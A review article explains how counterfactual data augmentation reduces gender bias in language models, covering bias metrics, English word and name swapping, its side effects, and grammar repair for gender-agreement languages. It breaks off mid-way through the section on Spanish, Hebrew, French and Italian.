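# Counterfactual data augmentation against gender bias in language models, and how far it works across languages

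## Gender bias in language models and how it is scored across languages

A language model assigns probabilities to words in context, based on text that people have written. The model is gender-biased if its output differs systematically by gender where gender should make no difference. For example, it may rate "he is an engineer" as more likely than "she is an engineer", or finish a sentence about a nurse with "she". One common remedy is counterfactual data augmentation (CDA). Developers take a body of text, add a copy of each sentence with the gendered words swapped, and train the model on both the originals and the copies, so that "doctor" occurs with "she" as often as with "he".

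Researchers developed CDA for English. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021) reviewed 304 papers and found that most of the work covered a single language, usually English or another language with plenty of digital text. Yet many languages mark gender quite differently from English, and some widely used models handle about a hundred languages. We need to know how a model acquires gender bias and what the available scores measure to judge whether CDA works in these settings, and whether English counterfactuals (the swapped copies) can correct a model's bias in its other languages.

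### How a model picks up the association

Developers often train a language model by hiding a word in a sentence, having the model guess it from the surrounding words, and adjusting the model to make the right word slightly more probable next time. They repeat this over billions of words. The procedure doesn't separate knowledge of the language from a record of who tends to hold which job. If "engineer" appears near "he" more often than near "she", guessing "he" reduces the average error, so the model learns to guess it. Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* that BERT, an early and much-studied model from Google, captures stereotypes along with meaning because guessing hidden words relies on which words occur together. When they put a blank in front of "is a doctor", BERT gave "He" a probability of 0.615. Part of that figure reflects "He"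 being a more common word in general, and a good score has to separate this from the word's association with doctors.

BERT is a masked model, which fills in a blank using the words on both sides. A generative model, such as those in the GPT family, predicts the next word using only the words before it, which lets it continue a text. Today's chatbots are generative. Much of the work on CDA in several languages uses masked models, which are smaller and take less compute to retrain.

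When a model's makers publish its training data, the gender imbalance in the text is easy to count. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, did this for OLMo, an open generative model, and its training collection, Dolma. They drew 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and counted gendered words in the same sentence as the occupation. Only 28 occupations leaned female, with "homemaker" the highest at 84.8%. They then gave the model neutral openings about a typical working day and counted gendered words in the continuations. The average distance from an even split between men and women was 0.25 in the data and 0.35 in the base model's output, so the model amplified the imbalance. Versions with further training on instructions and human preferences scored 0.21 and 0.25, and the second over-represented women in most occupations, although manual trades remained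 among the least female. Almost all of the 22 models covered in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) likewise overused "she" for female-typed jobs and "he" for male-typed ones.

Counting like this establishes only a correlation. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) provide evidence more relevant to CDA, because they edited the training data and observed how the bias changed. They tested partly trained versions of OLMo 2, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on sentences in which the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to, such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design". They selected the professions for which the model answered correctly only when the pronoun fitted the stereotype. They then took the batch of text the model had been trained on just before it showed this bias, changed the stereotypical pronouns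 to the opposite gender in every document that mentioned one of those professions, and reran that stretch of training.

In both models, the accuracy gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences shrank for male-typed and female-typed professions. The edit was cruder than CDA because it kept no original copies and changed pronouns unrelated to the profession. Still, the result is direct evidence that pronouns near job titles cause some of the bias, though Nadkarni and colleagues do not claim that they cause all of it.

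### Multilingual models

A multilingual model is one model trained on text in many languages. Google's mBERT and Facebook's XLM-R, both masked models, appear throughout the research on CDA. Each uses a single set of internal numbers for all its languages, and sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar internal representations across languages. Developers can therefore train such a model on a task in English, then use it for the same task in another language without any examples in that language. Vashishtha, Ahuja and Sitaram (2023) call this surprisingly effective in *On Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Biases in Multilingual Settings*.

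Correcting bias in one language might also reduce it in another. If "engineer" and its Hindi equivalent share much of their representation, weakening the link between "engineer" and "he" in English might weaken the Hindi link as well. But the correction may miss stereotypes that the model learned from Hindi text, such as those about Indian names or occupations, because they may have little connection to anything in the English sentences. Vashishtha and colleagues worry about this loss of cultural context.

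### Three ways of marking gender

English marks gender almost entirely in its pronouns. Changing "her" to "his" in "The doctor finished her shift" is enough to make the sentence about a man. English also has some words with gendered meanings, such as "father" and "waitress", and a word list can match most of these with their counterparts of the other gender.

Spanish and Hindi have gender agreement, a grammatical rule that makes articles, adjectives or verbs match a noun's gender. In Spanish, "the tired engineer" is *el ingeniero cansado* for a man and *la ingeniera cansada* for a woman, so all three words change. Hindi puts much of the marking on the verb. Its pronoun *vah* means both "he" and "she", so the verb distinguishes "he goes" (*jātā*) from "she goes" (*jātī*). Swapping a single word in either language can produce an ungrammatical sentence.

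A third group of languages marks gender little or not at all. Indonesian *dia* means "he" or "she", and so does Bengali *se*, so a program that swaps gendered pronouns has none to swap. These languages still have words for "mother" and "father", and text in them can express stereotypes through names and context.

Most of the experiments treat gender as binary, swapping "he" with "she" and comparing male sentences with female ones. This leaves out people whom neither word fits, and pronouns such as singular "they" in English and *hen* in Swedish. Stańczak and Augenstein list misgendering and the erasure of non-binary identities among the resulting harms.

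### CrowS-Pairs

For *CrowS-Pairs*, Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) paid crowd workers in the United States to write pairs of sentences that differ only in the words naming a group. Of the 1,508 pairs, 262 concern gender. In one of these, a sentence describes a discovery as surprising because it came from a female astrophysicist, and the other sentence replaces "female" with "male". The CrowS-Pairs score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher likelihood to the more stereotyped sentence, and the ideal score is 50.

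The likelihood needs some care, because common words would otherwise win merely by being common. (Their example is "John" against "Shaniqua".) So the words that differ stay visible throughout, and the test hides only the shared words, one at a time. It adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the hidden words:

$$\text{score}(S)=\sum_i \log P(u_i \mid U_{\setminus u_i}, M)$$

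Here $U$ is the set of shared words, $u_i$ is the one currently hidden, and $M$ is the set of words that differ. In an invented example with "he is an engineer" and "she is an engineer", a model gives "is" and "an" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 in both sentences, but gives "engineer" 0.02 after "he" and 0.01 after "she". The log probabilities sum to about −4.2 for the "he" sentence and −4.9 for the "she" sentence. The "he" sentence is more likely, so the pair counts towards the stereotype. If the same happens in 6 pairs out of 10, the score is 60, regardless of how large the difference is in each pair.

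On the gender pairs, BERT scored 58.0, and two later models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, scored 57.3 and 64.9. With only 262 pairs, choosing a sentence at random from each pair would give a score between about 44 and 56 in 95% of trials, so a shift of two or three points after CDA is weak evidence on its own. The pairs also reflect American stereotypes, and translating them introduces further faults.

Nangia and colleagues designed the score for masked models and knew of no tractable way to estimate the same quantity for generative ones. Researchers now apply the pairs to both, and *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) lists them as compatible with generative models through ordinary sentence probabilities. But the probability of a whole sentence includes the probability of "he" or "she" itself, so the score again reflects word frequency, which the original design excluded.

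### Multilingual Bias Evaluation

Writing new pairs like these for each language is expensive. *Gender Bias in Masked Language Models for Multiple Languages* (Kaneko, Imankulova and colleagues, 2022) proposed a score called Multilingual Bias Evaluation (MBE) that needs no annotators in the target language. It uses only a list of gendered English words and a parallel corpus (English texts with their translations), and has three steps.

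1. Find the English sentences that contain a male word or a female word but not both, and keep their translations. This yields a male set and a female set in the target language.
2. Compute the model's likelihood for each translated sentence, giving more weight to words on which the model's attention falls most heavily.
3. Compare every male sentence with every female one and take the percentage of comparisons in which the male sentence is likelier. Comparisons between similar sentences count for more.

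In symbols, with $A$ for the likelihood of a sentence and $C(m,f)$ for the similarity of a male sentence $m$ and a female sentence $f$:

$$\text{MBE}=100\times\frac{\sum_{m,f} C(m,f)\,\mathbb{1}[A(m)>A(f)]}{\sum_{m,f} C(m,f)}$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the male sentence is likelier and 0 otherwise. A small invented case shows the effect of the weighting.

| Male sentence | Female sentence | Similarity | Likelier |
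|---|---|---|---|
| He plays baseball | She is a nurse | 0.4 | male |
| He plays baseball | She plays tennis | 0.8 | female |
| He is a doctor | She is a nurse | 0.9 | male |
| He is a doctor | She plays tennis | 0.3 | female |

Male sentences win two comparisons out of four, which unweighted would give exactly 50. Weighted, they win 1.3 out of 2.4, or 54.2.

Kaneko and colleagues used MBE to score one model in each of eight languages. On TED talk transcripts, the scores ranged from 51.4 for Spanish to 55.7 for Arabic, all statistically distinguishable from the chance score of 50. On news text, the same Japanese, Russian and Indonesian models scored within about a point of 50 and were no longer distinguishable from chance. An MBE score therefore depends on the corpus as well as the model, and before-and-after comparisons are reliable only on the same text.

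The method also assumes that translation preserves gender. It did so in more than 80% of the sentences checked in German, Portuguese and Russian, but in only about 60% of those in Japanese, which often omits the subject. Indonesian, which uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", was not among the four languages checked.

Kaneko and colleagues also tested MBE on six models by comparing its scores with the ordinary scores on CrowS-Pairs gender examples that native speakers had translated into Japanese and Russian. The two scores differed by 0.03 to 5.1 points. With machine translation, the errors reached 9.9 points. MBE is therefore the better substitute for human translation, but an error of 5 points is about as large as most of the biases measured with it.

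MBE also measures something narrower than stereotyping. "He is a baseball player" and "she is a nurse" are both stereotypical, but the score records only which is likelier. A model could score 50 by rating male and female sentences as equally likely overall, even if it made every nurse a woman. *Multiple-Debias* (Liang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) points out that MBE also lacks an English version, so it cannot compare a model's bias in English with its bias in other languages.

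### Why distance from 50 matters

CrowS-Pairs and MBE both have their ideal score in the middle of the scale, so a lower score is not always better. Suppose a model starts at 58 on CrowS-Pairs, where 50 is neutral. If CDA lowers the score to 53, it has helped. A drop of 18 points to 40 would look like a larger improvement, but the model would then be 10 points below neutral, having started only 8 points above it. Such overcorrection does happen in practice.

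Some models score below 50 before any debiasing, so lowering their scores further would make them worse. The two Russian models that Kaneko and colleagues tested, for example, started at 46.95 and 48.85 on the human-translated pairs. Averages over several languages can also mislead, because scores of 42 in one language and 58 in another average to the ideal 50.

Vashishtha and colleagues therefore report $|50-\text{MBE}|$, and Liang and colleagues report the distance from 50 for both scores. Using the distance also avoids confusion about the direction of MBE. By the formula, a score above 50 means that male sentences are more likely, but one line in the original paper reverses this, and Vashishtha and colleagues repeat the reversal. However, the distance does not show the direction of the bias. Liang and colleagues report a distance of 8.48 for mBERT on their German translation of CrowS-Pairs,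 which could correspond to a score of 58.48 or 41.52.

### DisCo

The scores so far compare whole sentences, while DisCo, short for "discovery of correlations", is based on the words that a masked model puts into a blank. In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) wrote templates with one slot for a person and one for the model's answer, as in "Maria studied ___ at college". They filled the first slot from long lists of male and female names, or of gendered nouns such as "poetess", and kept the model's three most probable answers each time. They then used a chi-squared test to check whether each answer came up significantly more often for one gender, with a stricter threshold than usual because they ran so many tests.

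Suppose the lists hold 100 male and 100 female names, and only four answers occur. "Engineering" is among the top three for 90 of the men and 40 of the women, "art" for 30 of the men and 80 of the women, and "law" and "music" for 90 of each. Two of the four answers, "engineering" and "art", are therefore tied to gender. Webster and colleagues define DisCo as the number of gendered answers per template, so they would score this template 2. Vashishtha and colleagues use a later version that reports the share of answers that are gendered, from 0 to 1. If each distinct answer is counted once, the same template would score 0.5. The two scales are easy to confuse, but BERT's largest version scored 3.4 with names on the first, which is above the second scale's maximum.

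DisCo requires no prior list of stereotypes, so it is good at finding unexpected ones. When Webster and colleagues replaced the gender groups with random groups of names, the score fell to 0.0 or 0.1, so the associations they found were not noise. But DisCo does not measure the direction of an association, so if CDA reversed every stereotype in a model, the score would not change.

Gender agreement also makes bias harder to score. "Likes to" has a masculine and a feminine form in Hindi, so Vashishtha and colleagues had to write separate templates for men and women. The prompts therefore differ in more than the name, and some of the difference in the answers may be due to grammar. Delobelle and colleagues raise the same objection to scores of this kind in general. Such scores rest on the assumption that a profession should have no association with gender, but in a language with gendered nouns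 some association is correct. A Hindi DisCo score is best compared with an earlier Hindi score for the same model, and only loosely with an English one.

### SEAT

The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) works on a model's internal vectors, the lists of numbers by which it represents sentences. May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, adapted it from a test for single words. They put each word into a nearly empty sentence such as "This is ___", and measured how close the resulting vectors lie by their cosine, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. A gender test, in the form that *MABEL* (2022) gives as an illustration, compares scientists and engineers with artists and musicians in their closeness to male and female words. For any one word $w$, with male words $A$ and female words $B$, the association is the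 average cosine with the male words minus the average cosine with the female words (the bar marks an average),

$$s(w,A,B)=\overline{\cos}(w,A)-\overline{\cos}(w,B)$$

and the effect size for two groups of words $X$ and $Y$ is

$$d=\frac{\text{mean}_{x\in X}\,s(x,A,B)-\text{mean}_{y\in Y}\,s(y,A,B)}{\text{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

For example, "scientist" and "engineer" might be closer to the male words by 0.10 and 0.14, while "artist" and "musician" are closer to the female words by 0.06 and 0.02. The group averages are then 0.12 and −0.04. Dividing their difference, 0.16, by the standard deviation of the four values, about 0.095, gives an effect size of 1.7. Zero means no difference and a negative value means the reverse association, so here too, a score closer to zero indicates less bias.

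May and colleagues cautioned that although their test can detect bias, a null result does not show that a model has none. The test also gave inconsistent results for BERT. The association of men with mathematics and women with art was highly significant, but that of men with science and women with art was not significant, even though the two should be similar.

Even a stable bias score would not establish how the bias affects people. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, contrast a program that filters job applications and has a lower success rate for qualified women, which clearly harms them, with vectors in which male names lie closer to career words than female names do, where the consequence is unclear. Delobelle and colleagues advise dropping SEAT-type scores and testing models on real tasks. The main datasets they describe for this test whether models can predict occupations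 from biographies and work out whom a pronoun refers to, and these datasets are in English.

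## English: swapping gendered words and names

Two research groups developed the method independently in 2018 while working on coreference resolution, the task of deciding which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. In "The doctor ran because he is late", for example, the program should link "he" to the doctor. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) named and formally defined CDA in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, and also tried it on a language model. In *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) trained their programs on a corpus together with a gender-swapped copy of it.

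### The procedure

Lu and colleagues start with a hand-picked list of gendered word pairs, such as he–she, father–mother, king–queen and actor–actress. A program then works through the training data as follows.

1. Copy each training example.
2. In the copy, replace every word on the list with its partner. The swap runs in both directions, so "he" becomes "she" and "she" becomes "he".
3. Where a word has two possible partners, choose by grammar. "Her" corresponds to "him" in "I saw her" but to "his" in "her car". Part-of-speech tags, which label each word's grammatical role, tell the program which one it has found. "Her boss thanked her" then becomes "His boss thanked him".
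4. Leave a gendered word alone if it refers to the same person as a proper name. Otherwise "Queen Elizabeth" would become "King Elizabeth".
5. Keep the right answer for the example unchanged, and train on originals and copies together.

If $D$ is the original dataset, $x$ an input, $y$ its right answer and $c$ the swap, the augmented dataset is

$$D \cup \{(c(x),y) : (x,y)\in D\}$$

In coreference resolution, $y$ records which words refer to the same person. Changing "he" to "she" in "The doctor ran because he is late" leaves these links unchanged, so the model gets two examples that differ only in gender and have the same answer. Gender therefore no longer helps it find the answer. A language model needs no separate $y$ because it learns to predict the words of the text.

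Zhao and colleagues handled names differently, using a program to replace every name with a placeholder. "John went to his house" could then become "E1 went to her house", with no mismatch between name and pronoun. To build their list of swaps, they had crowd workers rewrite gendered phrases from the corpus for the opposite gender, then turned the most common rewrites into rules. Either procedure usually leaves an English sentence grammatical, but often would not in a language with gender agreement.

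### Two-sided, one-sided and substituted text

Suppose 100 sentences in a corpus mention a doctor, 80 with "he" and 20 with "she". Swapping the gendered words produces copies with 20 "he" sentences and 80 "she" sentences. Two-sided CDA trains on the originals and the copies, while one-sided CDA trains on the copies alone. *FairLangProc*, a Python package of debiasing methods (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025), offers this choice as a single setting. Counterfactual data substitution (CDS) instead swaps each document with probability one half and keeps only one version of it.

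| Training text | "Doctor" with "he" | "Doctor" with "she" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Two-sided CDA | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| CDS | about 50 | about 50 | 100 |
| One-sided CDA | 20 | 80 | 100 |

CDS balances the corpus because each sentence has an even chance of ending up with "he", whichever pronoun it started with. If there are 100 sentences and each is its own document, the number with "he" will fall between 40 and 60 in about 96% of runs. The proportion gets closer to half as the number of documents grows.

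One-sided CDA would teach a new model the opposite stereotype. It makes more sense for a model already trained on text with the original skew, since the inverted copies then counteract what the model has learned. However, it is hard to know when to stop, and too much training on the copies leads to overcorrection.

Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, proposed CDS because duplicating a corpus makes almost every word occur an even number of times. Hardly any word then occurs just once, as many do in natural text. They swap gendered words throughout a document or not at all, so that a person doesn't change gender halfway through. CDS also leaves half as much text to train on as CDA. In their tests it usually gave slightly less bias than the matching form of CDA, though many of the differences were not statistically significant.

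### The first results

Lu and colleagues measured bias with template sentences such as "The [occupation] ran because he was late". They compared how strongly the model linked the occupation to "he" and to "she", and averaged the difference over 20 templates for each occupation. The overall score was the average absolute value of these results across occupations, with 0 meaning no bias.

They then trained a coreference model on a standard English corpus of 2,408 documents, with and without CDA. With CDA, the bias score fell from 3.00 to 1.03, and the F1 score on the ordinary test set rose from 67.20 to 67.40. F1 combines the share of the model's links that are correct with the share of correct links it finds. In a second coreference model, bias fell from 2.95 to 0.93 and F1 fell by 0.08.

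Lu and colleagues compared CDA with an early projection method, which finds a "gender direction" in a model's word vectors and removes it. On the first model, projection alone reduced bias only to 2.03, while the two methods together reduced it to 0.51. On the second model, however, the combination overcorrected. Training with CDA and then applying the projection changed the average preference from 2.74 in favour of men to 2.03 in favour of women.

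They also trained a small language model from scratch on Wikipedia text and compared the probabilities of occupations after "He is a" and "She is a". CDA lowered the bias score from 0.054 to 0.029. Perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word (lower is better), rose only from 83.39 to 84.03. A cruder version of CDA, which swapped every listed word without accounting for names or grammar, lowered the bias score to 0.008. That result is less impressive than it looks because the researchers built the test sentences with the same crude swap.

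Zhao and colleagues used a harder test, WinoBias, with 3,160 sentences covering 40 occupations. Each sentence mentions two people by their jobs and uses a pronoun for one of them. They measured bias as the gap in F1 between sentences where the right answer fits the stereotype and sentences where it doesn't. On the more difficult type of sentence, the gap for a neural model with names replaced by placeholders was 21.3 points. Adding the swapped copies reduced it to 5.9, and using debiased word vectors as well reduced it to 1.1. F1 on the ordinary corpus changed by at most 0.2 points. CDA removed most of the measured bias in both teams' coreference experiments with almost no loss of accuracy, though both teams trained on the same standard corpus.

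### Why names matter

The exception for proper names avoids absurd sentences but leaves much of the bias in place. Hall Maudslay and colleagues give the example of a text about a man called Tom, in which "he" is a powerful executive. Since "he" refers to Tom, the program copies the text unchanged, and the corpus now contains the same male executive twice.

In the toy corpus, suppose half of the sentences name the doctor, so that the exception covers 40 sentences with "he" and 10 with "she". Their copies are identical to the originals, which gives 80 with "he" and 20 with "she". The other half balances at 50 and 50. The total is 130 to 70, so the share of "he" falls from 80% to 65% instead of 50%. For a word that occurs only with named people, the share would not fall at all, and the word would stand out more as male as the rest of the corpus became more balanced.

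Hall Maudslay and colleagues therefore swap names too. They took the 2,500 most frequent male and female first names from US Social Security records, and paired them by two properties:

- **Frequency.** If a program paired James with a rare name like Sybil, "Sybil" would suddenly appear in thousands of male contexts and become a new marker of them.
- **Gender-specificity.** If it paired John with Taylor, a name that both men and women have, a swapped sentence might still read as male.

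The researchers plot each name by its count for its more common gender and its count for the other gender. A standard matching algorithm then pairs the names one-to-one so that the total distance between paired names is as small as possible. Some names, such as Rose and Mark, are also ordinary words, so they use a program that recognises names in context before swapping.

They tested the methods on word2vec models trained on news text or Wikipedia. Word2vec is an older system that gives each word a single fixed vector. The table gives effect sizes from the word-level association test that SEAT is based on. The first test in each pair measures whether mathematics is closer to male words and art to female words, and the second replaces mathematics with science.

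| Training text | News, maths–art | News, science–art | Wikipedia, maths–art | Wikipedia, science–art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.64 | 1.51 |
| CDA, all listed words | 0.67 | 1.05 | 1.58 | 1.66 |
| CDA with the exception for names | 1.16 | 1.46 | 1.52 | 1.57 |
| CDS with name pairs | −0.19 | 0.48 | 1.05 | 1.37 |

On news text, the exception for names removed most of CDA's benefit. The scores stayed close to those for the original text and usually did not rise above them, although the example of Tom might suggest that they would. On Wikipedia, plain CDA helped very little even without the exception, and one score rose. A third test compared how close male and female first names were to career and family words. Plain CDA does not change names, and unsurprisingly it only lowered this score from 1.88 to 1.87 on Wikipedia. Name pairing did better in all four columns, but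 large associations remained on Wikipedia.

The main advantage of name pairing is that it reduces what Hall Maudslay and colleagues call indirect bias. Even if "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", it may still sit near "receptionist" and other words that used to lean female. To measure this, they took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender lean in the original vectors, half male and half female, and had a program sort them into two clusters. In the original vectors, the clusters matched the genders almost perfectly, a match measured as cluster purity. With CDS and name pairs, purity fell by 58% on news text and 39% on Wikipedia, an average of 49%.

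Much gender information remains. After the same treatment, a classifier could recover the original gender lean of 88.9% of words in the Wikipedia vectors. Hall Maudslay and colleagues do not think all of it should be removed, since "engineer" and "car" may have similar vectors for reasons that have little to do with gender.

### Odd and false sentences

Swapping words from a list ignores context. In *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, Tokpo and Calders (2023) ran the name-pairing method on real online biographies. When it changed a woman's biography to a man's, it turned her bachelor's and master's degrees into a "Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". In another biography, it changed Laura to Anthony but left "teaching herself" to program, because the list lacked "herself" and "himself". Swapping can also introduce factual errors, as when it changed King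 Bob, the subject of a children's book, to Queen Lula.

Some pairs on the list are questionable. Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out that pairing "manager" with "manageress" treats "manager" as a male word, although it has become neutral. Words such as "uterus" have no partner, so a swap can change a person's gender but not their anatomy.

CDA can work despite these errors. Tokpo and Calders deliberately made a dataset of biographies more imbalanced, then trained a classifier to predict whether each biography belonged to someone in a male-dominated or a female-dominated occupation. The gap between men and women in the rate of correct positive predictions was 0.105 with the original text. Swapping words and names reduced it to 0.045, even though the swapped text still contained errors such as "spinster" and "mistress".

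They also trained a generator to write better counterfactuals. To build its training data, one model finds words that look out of place in sentences swapped by the word list, a second replaces them with more natural words, and a third discards any sentence whose gender has not changed. From the remaining pairs of original and swapped sentences, the generator learns to produce the swapped sentence directly, and it can handle names and pronouns missing from the list.

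The generator got "himself" and "herself" right in many cases where the word list failed, but its measured advantage on the biographies was tiny. The gap between men and women was 0.043, against 0.045 for the word list, and the perplexity of the text was 59.7 against 59.8. The generator also changed details unrelated to gender, such as turning one nurse's bachelor's degree into a master's. This undermines the logic of CDA, which depends on the two versions differing only in gender.

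Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, kept the word list and added checks. Their grammar- and context-aware method first sets aside sentences whose keywords or dates suggest political or historical content, where a swap would probably produce a false statement. A large language model then chooses the replacement word in 80% of cases, and in the rest the method picks one at random from the list to preserve variety. Finally, a language model checks the result for grammar and factual sense.

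One person rated 100 sentences from each method and judged the decision correct in 77% of cases with the checks and 40% with basic swapping. A correct decision could mean producing a good counterfactual or sensibly leaving the sentence alone, so the checks may have produced fewer than 77 good new sentences. With a single rater, the exact figures are uncertain, but the 37-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

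The method with checks also balanced the corpus better than basic swapping. Male words made up about 72% of the gendered words in the original corpus. Basic swapping brought the split to within 12 percentage points of even, and the checked method brought it to within 8 while changing fewer than half as many sentences. The checked method did better because it estimated how many swaps the corpus needed, whereas basic swapping changed each eligible sentence with a probability of 50%.

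### Damage to fluency

Lu and colleagues found almost no loss of fluency when they trained a small model from scratch. Developers now more often fine-tune a finished model, training it further on counterfactuals, which can do much more damage. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) measured this damage with StereoSet, a benchmark that includes a score for how often a model prefers a meaningful continuation to a meaningless one. After ordinary CDA, this score fell from 79.87 to 68.41 for BERT and from 77.46 to 69.61 for GPT-2, an early generative model.

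Parihar and colleagues attribute the loss to the swapped sentences, which they consider too simple and too unlike the text the models first learned from. Their method, Context-CDA, has four steps.

1. Swap the gendered words in a corpus of news commentary.
2. Have a larger model, Llama-3-8B, rewrite each swapped sentence with more context.
3. Estimate how uncertain the smaller model is about the meaning of each rewritten sentence, and discard the most uncertain 30%. The estimate comes from sampling several rephrasings and grouping those that mean the same. If the probability is spread over many groups, uncertainty is high.
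4. Fine-tune the smaller model on the rest.

This restored most of the lost fluency, with scores of 78.67 for BERT and 75.25 for GPT-2. The evidence that it also removes more bias is weaker. On CrowS-Pairs, where the ideal score is 50, BERT's score fell from 58.01 to 54.96 with ordinary CDA and to 53.43 with Context-CDA. That difference of a point and a half is too small to mean much on this test, and for GPT-2, ordinary CDA came slightly closer to 50.

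A sentence rewritten with new context differs from the original in more than gender, and the larger model may add its own stereotypes. It is also uncertain whether swapping caused the original damage, because Parihar and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models with untouched ones, but not with models fine-tuned on the same news text without swaps. Long training on a narrow corpus can by itself make a model less fluent.

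### Separating the swap from the extra training

The same gap in the comparison affects claims about bias. If a model's bias score improves after fine-tuning on counterfactuals, the improvement might come from the swaps or from further training on new text. Görge and colleagues separated the two effects by also fine-tuning each model on a similar amount of unaltered text. They used three recent generative models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the models' CrowS-Pairs scores as percentages.

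| Model | Untouched | Fine-tuned on unaltered text | Fine-tuned on basic swaps | Fine-tuned on checked swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 52.5 | 51.3 | 56.6 | 53.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63.8 | 64.4 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1 | 60.3 | 63.1 | 62.5 |

Both kinds of swapping appear to improve the score of the untouched 8-billion-parameter model a little, but fine-tuning on unaltered text improved it more. The swaps did better than ordinary fine-tuning only in the middle row, by about three points, and they made the smallest model's score worse. The researchers had also filtered some strongly stereotyped sentences out of the debiased texts, so these differences are not due to swapping alone. Görge and colleagues note that many earlier studies compared a debiased model only with the untouched one. The gains those studies reported may therefore be too large.

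A simpler test showed a clearer effect. The researchers had the models complete sentences about stereotypically male and female occupations, such as "The nurse is a", and counted male and female words in the answers. For stereotypically male occupations, the 8-billion-parameter model gave about 80% male completions after fine-tuning on unaltered text and 53% after the checked swaps. For stereotypically female occupations, however, its female completions rose from about 60% to 74%. Basic swapping severely overcorrected the smallest model, which gave 85% female completions for stereotypically male occupations.

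The direction of the swaps explains much of this. Görge and colleagues replaced male words with female ones, because male words were more common in the corpus overall, and discarded the originals. (They call this one-sided CDA, although it differs from training on a fully swapped copy.) Suppose "nurse" occurs with "he" 20 times and "she" 80 times. Swapping half of the male sentences gives 10 and 90, which strengthens the stereotype. Two-sided CDA would give 100 and 100. The result is good evidence against swapping in one direction only, but weaker evidence about the standard method.

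### Loss of factual gender

Debiasing should weaken a language model's stereotypical association between "nurse" and "she" but preserve the factual one between "sister" and "she". If it weakens both, the model may start to call a sister "he". *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) introduces a benchmark with separate prompts for stereotypical and factual associations.

They found that models use many of the same internal connections to guess gender from a stereotype and to infer it from a pronoun. In Llama-3.1-8B, they identified the smallest set of connections that could reproduce most of the model's behaviour on the stereotype task. The same connections were enough to reproduce its full performance on the pronoun task.

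Veloso and Schütze then switched off the 50 neurons that contributed most to stereotypical predictions. The average probability of the stereotypical answer fell from 67.7% to 47.0%, which would count as a success on a bias benchmark. But the probability of the correct answer on factual prompts also fell, from 91.5% to 79.9%, and this loss would not show up on a benchmark that contains only stereotypes.

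CDA probably does less harm than switching off neurons, the method Veloso and Schütze tested. When CDA swaps "My sister said she is a nurse", it changes "sister" and "she" together, giving "My brother said he is a nurse". The noun and pronoun still match, so only the link between gender and "nurse" weakens. Faulty swaps are an exception, because pairing "Anthony" with "herself" teaches the model a false link.

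Hall Maudslay and colleagues found evidence for this in their word vectors. They tested analogies that should hold in an unbiased system, such as boy is to girl as nephew is to niece. On news text, the error rate was 9.3% before debiasing and 27.1% after the best version of the projection method. Vectors trained with CDA or CDS had lower error rates than the original vectors. It is not yet known whether the same holds for a large generative model. Testing this would require factual prompts like those in GKnow alongside the usual bias scores.

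## Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian: repairing grammar after the swap

In a language with gender agreement, swapping one gendered word usually means changing others to agree with it. Here is the Spanish for "The German engineer is very skilled", first about a man and then about a woman.

| | the | engineer | German | is | very | skilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | El | ingeniero | alemán | es | muy | experto |
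| Woman | La | ingeniera | alemana | es | muy | experta |

Making the engineer female in *El ingeniero alemán es muy experto* ("The German engineer is very skilled") changes four of the six words, giving *La ingeniera alemana es muy experta*. A word list that pairs *ingeniero* with *ingeniera* changes only one of them and produces *El ingeniera alemán es muy experto*, which has three agreement errors. If the list also included *el–la* and *experto–experta*, the program would swap words that don't refer to the engineer. In *El ingeniero compró el coche* ("The engineer bought the car"), the second *el* goes with *coche* and has to stay masculine. The program therefore has to identify which words agree with which noun, and the rules differ between languages. Hebrew verbs, unlike Spanish ones, agree with their subjects in gender.

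In *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019) devised a method that repairs the grammar of the rest of the sentence after the swap, and tried it on Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian. The method learns agreement from treebanks, which are collections of ordinary sentences with grammatical annotations, because they had no collection of matching masculine and feminine sentences.

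### The four steps

1. **Parse the sentence.** A program finds each word's part of speech, its dictionary form and its grammatical tags, such as "masculine, singular" for *ingeniero*. It also builds a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. *El* and *alemán* link to *ingeniero*, which in turn links to *experto*, as do *es* and *muy*.
2. **Change one noun.** The program changes the tag of *ingeniero* from masculine to feminine.
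3. **Infer the other tags.** A statistical model works out that *el*, *alemán* and *experto* should now be feminine too, and that *es* should stay as it is.
4. **Reinflect.** A neural network takes each dictionary form with its new tag and produces the right form. Given *experto* and "adjective, feminine, plural", for instance, it should produce *expertas*.

The third step is the new part. The network in the last step was already accurate, choosing the right form in 93% of cases in French, 95% in Hebrew and 98% in Spanish and Italian.

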